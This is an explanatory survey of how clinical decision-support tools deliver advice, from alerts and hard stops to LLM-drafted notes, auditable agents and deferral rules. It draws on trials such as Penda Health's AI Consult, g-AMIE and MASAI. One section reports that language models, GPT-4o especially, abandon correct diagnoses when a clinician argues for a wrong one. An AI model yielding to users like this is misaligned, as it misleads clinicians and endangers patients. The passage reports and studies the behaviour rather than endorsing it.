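A recommendation, unlike a strict shortlist, leaves every option open, so how much choice remains depends on how hard it is to do something else. If the system recommends treating the breathless man for heart failure, the hospital can deliver that advice in several ways. The table lists them from easiest to hardest to depart from.

| Form of delivery | What the clinician must do to go her own way |
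|---|---|
| Advice on request | Nothing; she sees the advice only if she asks for it |
| Passive notice | Nothing; she can leave an icon unopened |
| Interrupting alert | Close a window before she continues |
| Override with a stated reason | Select or type a reason |
| Preselected default | Notice the option that is already ticked and change it |
| Hard stop | Get the order released, for example by phoning the pharmacy |

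The order is only approximate. Unticking a box takes less effort than typing a reason, but a clinician who overlooks the box accepts the recommendation without knowing it. Names can also mislead. An Australian health district's “antibiotic hardstop” is actually a default that ends antibiotic orders after five days unless the prescriber sets a different length (Galimam, Panozzo and colleagues, 2022, *“Antibiotic hardstop” on electronic prescribing*).

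### Alerts and hard stops

A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Alerts can still help at such rates, because a prescriber who ignores nine warnings may act on the tenth. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies, mostly of alerts that interrupt the prescriber, and almost all the studies reported better prescribing.

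An override may also be a sensible delay. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert that recommended drugs for high blood pressure in people with chronic kidney disease. Doctors overrode more than half of the alerts. The reasons they chose most often were that they would repeat the measurement, review the record or talk to the patient. When they accepted an order the system had preselected, they went on to sign it only about a third of the time.

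Requiring prescribers to respond to an alert does not necessarily change what they prescribe. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) compared such an alert with a passive one. Both warned against combining warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with common anti-inflammatory painkillers. Requiring a response made no clear difference to prescribing.

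Blocking the order did make a difference in another trial that the same group published in 2010. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes the trial, which concerned warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes patients on warfarin much more likely to bleed. Nearly 2,000 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals took part. In the control group, pharmacists phoned prescribers about the interaction, as was already standard practice. In the other group, a pop-up window blocked the order. The prescriber could stop the first drug, phone the pharmacy, or record that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. Clinicians used this last option for only seven alerts, even though it involved no pharmacist.

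The researchers counted an alert as successful if the clinician did not re-enter the order within ten minutes. That happened after 57% of the 194 alerts. In the control group, 148 orders would have set off the alert, and clinicians dropped 13.5% of them. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then steadily declined, although the groups still differed at the end.

The university's ethics board at first questioned whether it was right to deny the control group the alert. About six months in, the board stopped the trial because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients. One waited a day for warfarin, another waited three days for it, a third waited three days for the antibiotic, and a fourth, who was critically ill, did not get preventive doses of the antibiotic. In the records, the researchers found no clot or infection that the delays could have caused. But only 52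 patients had set off the alert, so it held up needed treatment for about one in 13 of them. The researchers did not establish how many bleeds the alert prevented, so nobody knows whether it did more good than harm. Formally, clinicians could have obtained each of these drugs with a phone call.

### Green, yellow and red in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has tried milder ways of delivering advice from a language model. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. In the first version of Penda's tool, AI Consult, clinicians had to click a button for advice, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. Penda then rebuilt it to run in the background. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied this second version. Whenever a clinician moves on from an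 important field, such as the notes, the diagnosis or the drugs, the model reviews the entries so far and returns a colour.

| Signal | Meaning | What the clinician must do |
|---|---|---|
| Green tick | No concerns | Nothing |
| Yellow bell | Moderate concerns | Nothing; opening the advice is optional |
| Red pop-up | A safety-critical problem | View and acknowledge it before continuing, then change the decision or leave it |

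Early versions raised too many red alerts over gaps in the patient's history, so Penda relaxed that rule but kept red alerts for missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse.

Penda randomly gave the tool to about half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. From January to April 2025, the study covered 20,589 visits with the tool and 18,990 without it. The model also ran for clinicians without the tool, but its alerts were hidden from them, so the researchers knew which alerts would have appeared. A panel of 108 doctors then rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI.

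In the main period, from March onwards, clinicians with the tool made 32% fewer errors in taking histories, 10% fewer in ordering tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35 to 29 per 100 visits, and treatment errors from about 57 to 49.

The tool had much less effect in its first month. Between 35% and 40% of visits ended with at least one problem still red, about the same share as among clinicians who could not see the alerts. The early reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were small and could have been due to chance. Penda then had respected colleagues coach the others and showed each clinician how often they left problems in red and how they ranked among their peers. The share of visits left in red fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it.

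Penda had also fixed technical delays in the first month, so coaching may not explain the whole change. Still, clinicians kept the same formal right to refuse, but they refused about half as often once their managers were watching. The share of visits in which the model's first response was red also fell, from 45% to 35%. Clinicians may have learned to make fewer common mistakes, or they may partly have learned what to write to avoid a red response.

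Some refusals were probably right. The doctors on the panel found no treatment error in 32% of the visits that ended with the treatment still marked red, and found an error in 34% of those that ended with it marked green. One clinician complained that the tool kept marking injections red even when the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting everything.

The study's panel judged records rather than patients, and AI Consult encourages fuller notes, so part of the improvement may be in the documentation. Pairs of doctors who rated the same record agreed only moderately better than chance on whether it contained an error. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. About a week after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group did not feel better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model powered the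 tool, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

A later trial with funding from the Gates Foundation looked mainly at patient outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failure within 14 days included unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to more advanced care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the margin of error included no effect. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so a smaller benefit remains possible. Expert reviewers again rated the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans as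 better with the tool.

The reviewers also examined 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Clinicians followed it fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The reviewers considered the clinician's response justified in only 28%. Unlike the earlier study, this trial added no incentives to follow the advice. It still used GPT-4o, which is now several generations old. A current model would probably give better advice, but most of the advice was already sound, so this improvement would not by itself stop clinicians from disregarding it.

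### Adjustment within limits

Penda's clinicians could change anything. Another design lets people adjust a recommendation only slightly, for example by raising or lowering a suggested dose by up to 10%. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested this idea in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). People often abandon an algorithm once they know it makes mistakes, even if their own are worse. Participants predicted how students had ranked on a standardised test, and chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or for those of a statistical model. About a third chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, but about three-quarters did when they could move each forecast by up to ten percentiles. In a further experiment, about as many people chose the model when the limit was two percentiles as when it was ten.

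People who could adjust the model also forecast better, largely because more of them used it. Gubaydullina and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2022 and again found that letting people change the output slightly made them more willing to use an algorithm. Influence over the algorithm's inputs had only a limited effect.

A narrow limit on adjustments keeps clinicians from making a good model's estimates much worse, but it also blocks large corrections that are right. Suppose the model gives a patient a 4% chance of a clot, and the clinician then finds a swollen calf, which triples the odds. The chance rises to 11%, just above the 10% at which a scan was worthwhile in the earlier example. If she may move the estimate by only five percentage points, she can raise it only to 9%, and the patient goes without a scan. The participants who predicted test scores had no such information that the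 model lacked.

### Recommendations that act as defaults

Ranking clinicians by how often they leave alerts in red discourages them from refusing recommendations, even though nothing blocks a refusal. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model this kind of pressure mathematically in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. In their model, a person chooses between a safe and a risky action and wants to avoid mistakes, but a mistake made against the system's advice hurts her more than the same mistake made following it. She may fear an audit or blame. She may also treat the advice as a reference point and feel losses relative to it especially strongly, as people often do in psychological experiments.

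The 10% threshold for a scan assumed that missing a clot does nine times as much harm as an unnecessary scan. If the system recommends a scan and the clinician minds a missed clot twice as much when she has ignored that advice, the ratio becomes 18 to 1 and her threshold drops to 1/19, or about 5%. She then scans some patients she would otherwise judge not to need it. If the system advises against a scan and she minds an unnecessary scan four times as much when she has ignored that advice, the ratio becomes 9 to 4 and her threshold rises to 4/13, or about 31%. She would then not scan the breathless man, even if she still put his chance of a clot at 25% after taking the system's advice into account.

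If clinicians are reluctant to refuse a recommendation, one remedy is to give it less often. For example, the system should recommend scans only at a higher probability. Another remedy is to give no advice in borderline cases. McLaughlin and Spiess illustrate their model with a person and an algorithm who each have a private clue, equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. In medical terms, the patient has a clot if the two clues add up to at least 1.

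Suppose that missed clots and unnecessary scans are equally bad. An algorithm that advises on every patient recommends a scan if its clue is at least one half. An algorithm that sometimes withholds advice recommends a scan in the top third of its range, recommends against one in the bottom third, and gives no advice in the middle. The share of wrong decisions then works out like this:

| Algorithm's advice | Clinician weighs it against her own clue | Clinician always follows it |
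|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 25% |
| For every patient | 12.5% | 25% |
| None in the middle third | 8.3% | 13.9% |

A clinician who always follows the advice gains nothing from having it for every patient, because she never uses her own clue. When the algorithm gives no advice in the middle third, she has to use her clue for the patients about whom the algorithm's evidence is least informative. A clinician who weighs the advice also benefits, because she can infer from its absence that the algorithm's evidence is balanced, but she gains less.

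*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) reports an online experiment that partly supports this idea. In it, 1,083 people each made 25 hiring decisions about invented applicants. They knew which job each applicant wanted, while the algorithm used only the applicant's personality type. Using either piece of information perfectly would have made 76% of decisions correct. All the applicants for engineering jobs were good, but only some of those for sales and communications jobs were.

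| Algorithm's advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| Its best prediction for every applicant | 76.2% |
| The same, but withheld for two of the five personality types | 78.8% |
| Advice for every applicant, designed for sales and communications jobs only | 81.6% |

Withholding some advice helped, but the most successful algorithm always gave advice. Its designers assumed that people would recognise without help that the engineers were good applicants, so they designed the advice for applicants who were hard to judge. A hospital could similarly train a system on the patients whom its clinicians tend to misdiagnose. However, the hospital would know much less about its patients than the study's participants knew about the applicants. The participants could consult a chart of the whole applicant pool and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

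### Who gives an opinion first

The effect of a recommendation may also depend on whether the clinician has already formed a view. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers at two Nigerian clinics drafted a care plan for each patient before receiving feedback from a language model, and could then revise the plan.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders. Seventy US doctors worked through up to six written cases with a specially instructed version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's opinion before giving their own. The other group answered first, then entered their answers into the system and could revise them. In both groups, the system could also compare the doctor's opinion with its own, list the points of disagreement and critique each diagnosis.

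Doctors scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion before giving their own, 82% when they saw it afterward, and 75% without it. The AI alone scored 87%. The three-point difference could be due to chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps alone, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored about nine points higher than those who saw it second. Doctors who saw it second improved their answers on these parts in 52 cases and made them worse in 12.

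Both groups gained much more than the doctors in the earlier GPT-4 trial, who worked on the same cases with an ordinary chatbot and barely improved. Everett and colleagues attribute the difference to the structured workflow, because the AI alone scored about the same in both trials. But the later participants also had more experience with AI, so the workflow may not explain the whole difference.

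These results are weak grounds for showing clinicians on a ward the AI's opinion before they form their own. The AI did better than the unaided doctors and the written cases contained all the facts, so relying on its opinion usually helped. At a bedside, the clinician has to gather the facts herself, and if she reads "heart failure" before she examines the patient, she may not check his calves for signs of a clot.

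The doctor's opinion can also influence the AI's. Everett and colleagues checked a sample of 58 cases. The AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the doctor answered first, and in 3% when the AI did.

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested how a clinician's reasoning affects the diagnoses that AI models list, using 21 versions of eight models and 61 difficult published cases. Each model received a case alone, then with an expert's reasoning, then with reasoning that lacked the right diagnosis. The expert's reasoning made the models list the right diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average, partly because they could copy it. The misleading reasoning made them list it 5.4 points less often. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's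 hardly fell. AI Consult used GPT-4o to review diagnoses that clinicians had already entered, so a wrong diagnosis may have led it to miss some errors, although nobody has tested this.

A model that resists bad arguments may also resist good ones. GPT-4o always switched to the right diagnosis when a clinician argued for it, but it also abandoned a right diagnosis 97% of the time when the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. Versions of GPT-5 set to reason longer abandoned a right diagnosis 6% to 7% of the time but accepted a correct argument only about 27% of the time.

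Lopez and colleagues added a statement to the prompt that the clinician was not confident in her reasoning. The three models they tested then recovered most or all of the correct diagnoses they had lost to misleading input, and they still benefited from expert input. Clinicians can also keep their diagnosis and the model's from influencing each other by writing theirs down before reading the model's, and leaving it out of the prompt until the model has answered.

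### Chat assistants

The designer of an alert decides in advance whether it will show one answer or several. In a chat, the form of the answer depends partly on how the clinician words the request and how the developer has trained the model to treat a user's choices. A clinician who asks why a man is breathless may get one diagnosis, a ranked list or a follow-up question about his legs.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models asks them to respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview. Claude may voice concerns about how a user wants something done, but should then generally do it the user's way. It should offer balanced perspectives, be wary of promoting its own views and encourage independent thinking, but still give honest assessments rather than vague answers that merely avoid controversy. The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec similarly ask the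 assistant to point out when a request may conflict with the user's broader goals, while respecting the user's final decision. The assistant should also not steer users towards an agenda of its own or change factual answers to please them.

Neither document specifies how many diagnoses a clinician should get. Both allow a single recommendation if it comes with an honest account of the model's uncertainty. Respecting the user's choice is more complicated in medicine because the clinician is deciding for someone else. If she asks only for the dose of a heart-failure drug but mentions that the patient has a swollen calf, both documents favour raising the possibility of a clot and then helping her with the dose.

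## Drafts that a clinician edits and signs

With a draft, the software also writes the orders, the record and the message to the patient, which a recommendation leaves to the clinician, and she has to sign them. She can agree with one click, but disagreeing can mean rewriting several connected passages. If the breathless man's clinician suspects a clot, she has to change the diagnosis, the drug, the tests and the ward, because the software chose them all assuming heart failure.

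### An interview without advice

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes guardrailed AMIE, or g-AMIE, a version of Google's experimental AI for medical conversations. It interviews patients by text chat but may not give them individual medical advice, meaning a diagnosis or a test, treatment or change of habits suggested for that patient. A physician reviews the case later, when she has time, and decides what advice to send.

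The interview has three phases. The system first takes a general history, updating a summary of the patient and using that summary to choose the next question. Once it has a preliminary list of diagnoses, it asks questions to distinguish between them. Finally, it gives the patient its summary, invites corrections and explains that a physician will see the transcript. A second AI agent checks each reply before the patient sees it and tries up to three times to remove any individual advice. When a patient actor asked whether the problem could be cancer, g-AMIE said it could not discuss specific possibilities.

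A third agent then writes a note in the four parts of the SOAP format, which doctors have used since the 1960s.

| Part | What it contains | For the breathless man |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | What the patient reports | Short of breath since the evening |
| Objective | Examination findings, measurements and test results | Fluid on the X-ray |
| Assessment | The likely diagnosis, the alternatives and the reasons | Heart failure, with pneumonia less likely |
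| Plan | Tests, treatment, referrals and follow-up | A fluid-draining drug and an ultrasound of the heart |

The agent writes the parts in this order, so it summarises the facts before it interprets them. It ends with a message to the patient that explains the diagnosis and the next steps.

The physician sees the transcript, the note and the message side by side, on a screen that the researchers designed with ten outpatient doctors. She can edit every part of the note and the message, then either send the message or request a follow-up consultation. She has no option to ask the patient one more question, and physicians who used the system wanted more flexible ways to contact patients. The system therefore gave them wide formal discretion over the wording but little over what to do next.

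### Sixty simulated consultations

Patient actors played each of 60 scenarios three times, once with g-AMIE, once with a physician early in independent practice, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant (US clinicians who often work under a physician's supervision). Like g-AMIE, the human interviewers had to avoid giving advice and write a note and a message. More experienced physicians then reviewed all the drafts without knowing who had done the interview, and another group of physicians rated the results.

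| Result | g-AMIE | Physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Important warning signs asked about | 64.2% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
| First-listed diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Correct next steps included in the plan | 38.5% | 32.9% | 34.1% |
| Message accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
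| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 20.0% | 16.7% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

The comparison put the human interviewers at a disadvantage. They had no training in this way of working, and physicians in particular are used to discussing a diagnosis as they take a history. Vedadi and colleagues warn against using the results to measure clinicians' ability in practice. The study is better evidence that an AI can conduct a restricted interview and produce a usable draft.

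The results for the review are less encouraging. The reviewing physicians thought about 40% of all the sections they read needed a clinically important change, and they consistently corrected details the AI had invented. But their edits to g-AMIE's drafts improved the diagnoses in only 4 of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. The independent raters also thought the reviewers had failed to edit the message to the patient appropriately in 43% of cases.

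A draft that starts out good has more room to get worse, which may explain part of this result. Some edits also had purposes that the ratings didn't capture, such as shortening a note or making it suitable for billing. The edits tended to worsen the choice of tests but improve the follow-up advice. Even so, the study gives little reason to expect that a physician's review will correct a capable AI's diagnoses.

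Physicians spent about 40% less time reviewing g-AMIE's work than a full text consultation took in an earlier study. The saving is approximate because no physician in the new study did a full consultation. Reviewers spent slightly longer on g-AMIE's drafts than on the human ones, probably because its notes were much longer. They found the reading and editing demanding.

### From actors to patients

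Google has since tested AMIE with real patients, in a study with a different design. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 adults chatted with it up to five days before an urgent-care appointment in Boston. This version told patients about possible diagnoses, and a physician watched every conversation live and could stop it. The clinician who saw the patient received the transcript and a summary, but no treatment plan to sign.

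The supervisors never had to stop a conversation. For the 98 patients who kept their appointments, AMIE's list included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases and put it first in 56%. These figures may somewhat overstate AMIE's accuracy, because in about half of the cases no test confirmed the final diagnosis, and the clinicians who made it could have read AMIE's list beforehand. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the chat improved care.

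In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, clinicians said they hadn't had a chance to read the transcript or summary before the appointment. Research staff had emailed the documents outside the clinic's record system, so better software might reduce this number. These clinicians still had to see the patient, but a physician who signs a g-AMIE draft without reading it might have no later opportunity to notice a mistake.

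A randomised trial should provide stronger evidence. *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (Schaekermann and Chen, 2026) announced one with Included Health, a US healthcare company. Google has since launched the trial but has not yet published results.

Many clinicians already sign a simpler kind of draft, a visit note written by software that listens to the conversation. Checking these notes can work well. The review *For the record* cites a finding that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. The clinician took part in the conversation and can compare the note with her memory, whereas a physician who reviews g-AMIE's work has only the transcript.

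Drafted replies to patients' messages have done less well. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in pilots in working clinics, few clinicians used the drafts, nearly all drafts needed edits, and time savings were inconsistent. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that researchers compared AI replies with real ones and concluded that physicians may spend longer editing a draft than writing the reply themselves.

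### Errors that fit the form

A fixed form has practical advantages over free text. A reader can check one field at a time, software can reject an impossible date, and a hospital can compare the draft with the signed version to see what the clinician changed. The signature also identifies who approved the result, but a wrong entry can still look correct to the person signing.

In *Who Fails Where?*, Li, Deslandes and colleagues (2026) had language models fill in a 185-field form from each of 49 ultrasound reports on endometriosis, a disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body. The best model got about 26 fields wrong per report (86% correct), and a research assistant got about 3 wrong (98.4% correct). The researchers used small models that could run on a local computer, so current leading models would probably make fewer errors.

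The model and the human assistant made different kinds of errors. The model did well on dates and numbers but had trouble with negation and with matching a doctor's wording to the right category. In an invented example, a report says "no nodule seen behind the womb" and the model enters "nodule: present". An automatic check accepts the entry because "present" is a permitted value, so a reader can discover the mistake only by going back to the report. The assistant rarely misunderstood the medical content. Typical human errors were clerical, such as copying a nodule's three dimensions into one field instead of three.

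Li and colleagues suggest that software check the format while people concentrate on the fields that require interpretation, with each field linked to the sentence it came from. Telling the model which seven fields mattered most barely improved its accuracy.

Omissions are harder to catch because there is no entry to check. In one case, g-AMIE left a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen out of its note, then counted the absence of that pain as a reason an inflamed gallbladder was less likely. The note was internally consistent, so a physician could find the error only by checking the transcript. If the breathless man's note doesn't mention leg swelling, the clinician can't tell from the note whether he had none or nobody asked.

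Even the full transcript may not show a physician what the AI missed, because the AI chose its later questions to distinguish between the diagnoses it was already considering. If a clot was not among them, it may never have asked about the man's calves, and the transcript might not contain the clue.

*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI drafts that found six omissions and one invented entry, for a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who used that draft removed the invented treatment, and the least experienced one left it in. When the same physicians wrote notes by hand for the six cases with omissions, they left out the same item in 21 of 36 notes. Many of the missing items were therefore probably minor.

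### Plans that keep the alternatives open

A draft with a single plan encourages the reader to treat the main question as settled. *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that drafts several possible treatments instead. For each, it lists what doctors must find out first and what they should do if the answer is unfavourable or remains unknown.

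One patient, aged 68, seemed to have a recurrence of lung cancer after surgery but also had scarred lungs and needed continuous oxygen. Radiotherapy might control the tumour, but it could permanently damage the patient's remaining lung function. The system ranked a cautious form of local radiotherapy first, kept a more intensive treatment as an option, and listed gentler palliative radiotherapy or supportive care as the fallback. Before treatment, doctors were to confirm the recurrence, check whether the cancer had spread and assess the lungs. They would go ahead with local treatment if the results were good, switch to the fallback if they were bad, and stay with the cautious option and reassess if they were unclear.

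Wang and colleagues tested the system with 250 physicians at 98 institutions. Each physician wrote plans for nine cases, with three done without help, three with a reference tool and three with the system. A panel of senior specialists had already set out what a good plan for each case should cover. The plans scored 53.4 out of 100 without help, 61.1 with the reference tool and 66.3 with the system. The reference tool drew on the same knowledge as the system, so the system's five-point lead over it probably came from how it organised the material. The largest gains were in the treatment options that physicians considered and the conditions they attached to them.

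These scores measure which options and conditions a plan mentions, and the system is built to list them. No patient received treatment based on the plans. The system's own drafts scored 19 points higher than the plans physicians wrote with its help. Either the physicians dropped useful material or they left out items they had good reason to think unnecessary, and the scores don't show which.

A conditional draft could still help a clinician who has not thought of every diagnosis. For the breathless man, it might read "continue treating heart failure if the ultrasound shows a weak heart; otherwise, scan for a clot." She would then be prompted to reconsider the diagnosis when the result arrives. But by signing the draft, she would also be approving actions that depend on results nobody has seen yet.

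### A log of what the system read

Recording how the system reached a draft also makes the draft easier to question. In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an agent they built for emergency and intensive care. It chooses from fixed menus instead of writing text. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every option, such as examining the patient's records, requesting a scan or settling on a diagnosis, and a simple program carries out the most probable one. The system logs the question, the information it had at the time, the probabilities and the rule it applied. A reviewer can remove one test result and rerun the decision within seconds.

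One patient had abdominal pain shortly after having their gallbladder removed. From the history alone, the agent estimated an 89% probability of an inflamed gallbladder, even though the patient no longer had a gallbladder. Its estimate for a clot in the lung was 5% at first, then rose to 45% after an abdominal scan and 96% after a chest scan. A finished note that listed only "pulmonary embolism" would have left out both the initial error and the result that corrected it.

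The researchers also asked three intensive-care clinicians to predict whether the patient would die in each of 72 cases, and then to review the agent's predictions. The agent had typically read about half of the available records. In 196 of the 216 reviews, the clinicians found that it had read every essential record, and in 182 they called its prediction at least defensible.

That approval is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because a reviewer can confirm that a prediction was reasonable on the evidence without being able to tell that it is wrong. Bao and colleagues deliberately included many cases that the agent got wrong, and 99 of the 216 reviews concerned a wrong prediction about death within 90 days. Clinicians did not call the prediction defensible in only 34 reviews, so they accepted a wrong prediction in at least 65 of those 99. They may not have been careless, since most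 of them had made the same mistake in 20 of the 33 cases.

The log was more useful for explaining errors in diagnosis. The agent was confident but wrong in four of 546 past emergency admissions, and the researchers traced each error to a single imaging report. In three of these cases, the agent reached the right diagnosis once the researchers removed the report. In the fourth, an ultrasound report suggested an inflamed gallbladder, but the patient had an inflamed pancreas. The log showed that the agent had never ordered the blood test for pancreatic inflammation.

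A clinician is unlikely to read such a log before every signature, because the agent answered an average of 233 questions per case. Reading a short summary first and opening the full log when something seems wrong would be more practical. Nobody has yet tested whether clinicians who have the log make better decisions about patients.

### Whether a signature reflects judgement

*Regulating the drafting fiction* finds that official guidance on AI note-taking treats the clinician's check before signing as the main safeguard. But the check is often partial. In a survey, *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, health workers reported checking about 70% of AI-drafted content on average, and those who trusted the tools more checked less. Some may have sensibly skipped the passages least likely to be wrong.

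The time a clinician spends on a draft can show that she did not review it. A 500-word note takes about two minutes to read, so if she signs it after ten seconds, she hasn't read it all. A longer time is only weak evidence that she read it, because she may have been on the phone.

The amount of editing is also an ambiguous sign of how carefully a clinician read a draft. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words in AI-written visit notes, with averages for individual physicians ranging from 2% to 69%. They left 15% of the notes untouched, but those notes may have needed no changes. In the audit of discharge drafts, at most 7 of the 50 had an omission or an invented entry, so a physician could have signed 43 of them unchanged without missing any of those errors. The content of the edits is more informative than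 their number. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that changes to orders, symptoms, drugs and diagnoses were much more common than changes of style, which suggests that many clinicians read for substance.

Better evidence would come from comparing each draft with its edited version and, where possible, checking both against what later happened to the patient. The g-AMIE study compared the two versions using expert ratings and found that edits, though well meant, improved 4 diagnoses and worsened 13.

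The most direct way to test clinicians' review is to plant errors in the drafts. A hospital could insert a wrong dose into some drafts, delete a finding such as a swollen calf from others, and count how many of these errors clinicians correct. It should also include sound drafts to see how often clinicians make them worse, and it would have to keep every altered note out of patients' records. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes an experiment with 200 radiology reports in which senior radiologists caught 89% of the planted errors and other radiologists caught 80%. But these radiologists had been assigned to find errors, and a clinician with a full waiting room who expects the draft to be right would probably catch fewer.

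## Letting the AI decide some cases alone

A clinician who signs drafts has to approve every case, even if she reads many of them only in part. A hospital can instead let the AI decide some cases without her and leave the rest entirely to her. Researchers call a rule for dividing the cases deferral. Van Kolfschooten describes a simple version in which software classifies medical images as positive or negative and a health professional sees the original image only in borderline cases.

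### When to pass a case on

The AI should keep a case if it is likely to do at least as well as the clinician, after allowing for the cost of her time. For a given case, let a be the probability that the AI gets it wrong, h the probability that the clinician does, and c the cost of her time, measured in errors. The AI decides alone if

a ≤ h + c

and otherwise passes the case on. If the hospital would accept one extra error to save 100 readings, c is 0.01. If some errors do more harm than others, a and h should stand for expected harm instead.

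Earlier programs that could decline a case did so when they were unsure, whether or not a person would do better. In *Predict Responsibly* (2018), Madras, Pitassi and Zemel also took the clinician's chance of error into account. Under their rule, an AI with a 20% chance of error keeps the case if the clinician's chance is 25%. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), Mozannar and Sontag found a way to train the AI and the rule together so that the division of cases between AI and clinician approaches the best possible one as the training data grow.

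Suppose a hospital has 1,000 scans, and the AI errs on 2% of the 600 easy ones and 20% of the 400 hard ones. Clinicians err on 8% of both kinds. (These numbers are invented.) The AI alone would make 12 + 80 = 92 errors, and clinicians alone would make 80. If the AI reads the easy scans alone and passes the hard ones to clinicians, the total is 12 + 32 = 44 errors, and clinicians read 400 scans instead of 1,000.

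This large gain depends on clinicians finding the hard scans no harder than the easy ones, and on the AI being able to tell the two apart. The table changes one of these assumptions at a time. Clinicians alone would make 80 errors in every row.

| Situation | AI's errors on the 600 scans it keeps | Clinicians' errors on the other 400 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians err on 8% of all scans | 12 | 32 | 44 |
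| Clinicians err on 4% of easy scans and 14% of hard ones | 12 | 56 | 68 |
| Clinicians err on 2% of easy scans and 17% of hard ones | 12 | 68 | 80 |
| The AI's confidence is no better than chance | 55 | 32 | 87 |
| A new scanner makes the AI err on 10% of the scans it rates as easy | 60 | 32 | 92 |

People and AI often struggle with the same cases, as the experiments with shortlists suggested, so a real hospital should expect to prevent fewer than 36 errors. If the clinicians are as good as the AI on easy scans, dividing the work prevents no errors, though it still saves them 600 readings.

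Misplaced confidence is more dangerous because it can leave patients worse off than if the hospital had no AI. An AI that picks its 600 scans at random keeps about 240 hard ones. With the new scanner, the AI still rates the same scans as easy, and clinicians have no reason to notice the extra errors because they no longer see those scans.

### Eye and breast screening

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, and early treatment can prevent blindness. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR (now LumineticsCore), software that checks photographs of the retina for this damage without a clinician interpreting them. Staff at an ordinary clinic take the photographs, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in 12 months.

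*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff et al., 2018) tested software that diagnoses diabetic eye disease on its own at ten US primary care sites. The software detected 87% of the patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of the others. If 100 of every 1,000 patients had more than mild disease, the software would clear about 830 people, and 13 of them would have it. However, many people with diabetes miss their yearly eye exam, so without the software, any disease they have would often go undetected.

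Breast screening in Sweden has adopted a more cautious division of work. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial, an AI scored each one from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9 and two read those with a 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI therefore never closed a case alone, and its score determined only whether a second radiologist would read the mammogram.

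*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the scans went to a single reader. For 1,000 women, that means roughly 1,100 readings (900 scans read once and 100 read twice) instead of 2,000. This 45% reduction is close to the 44% given in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

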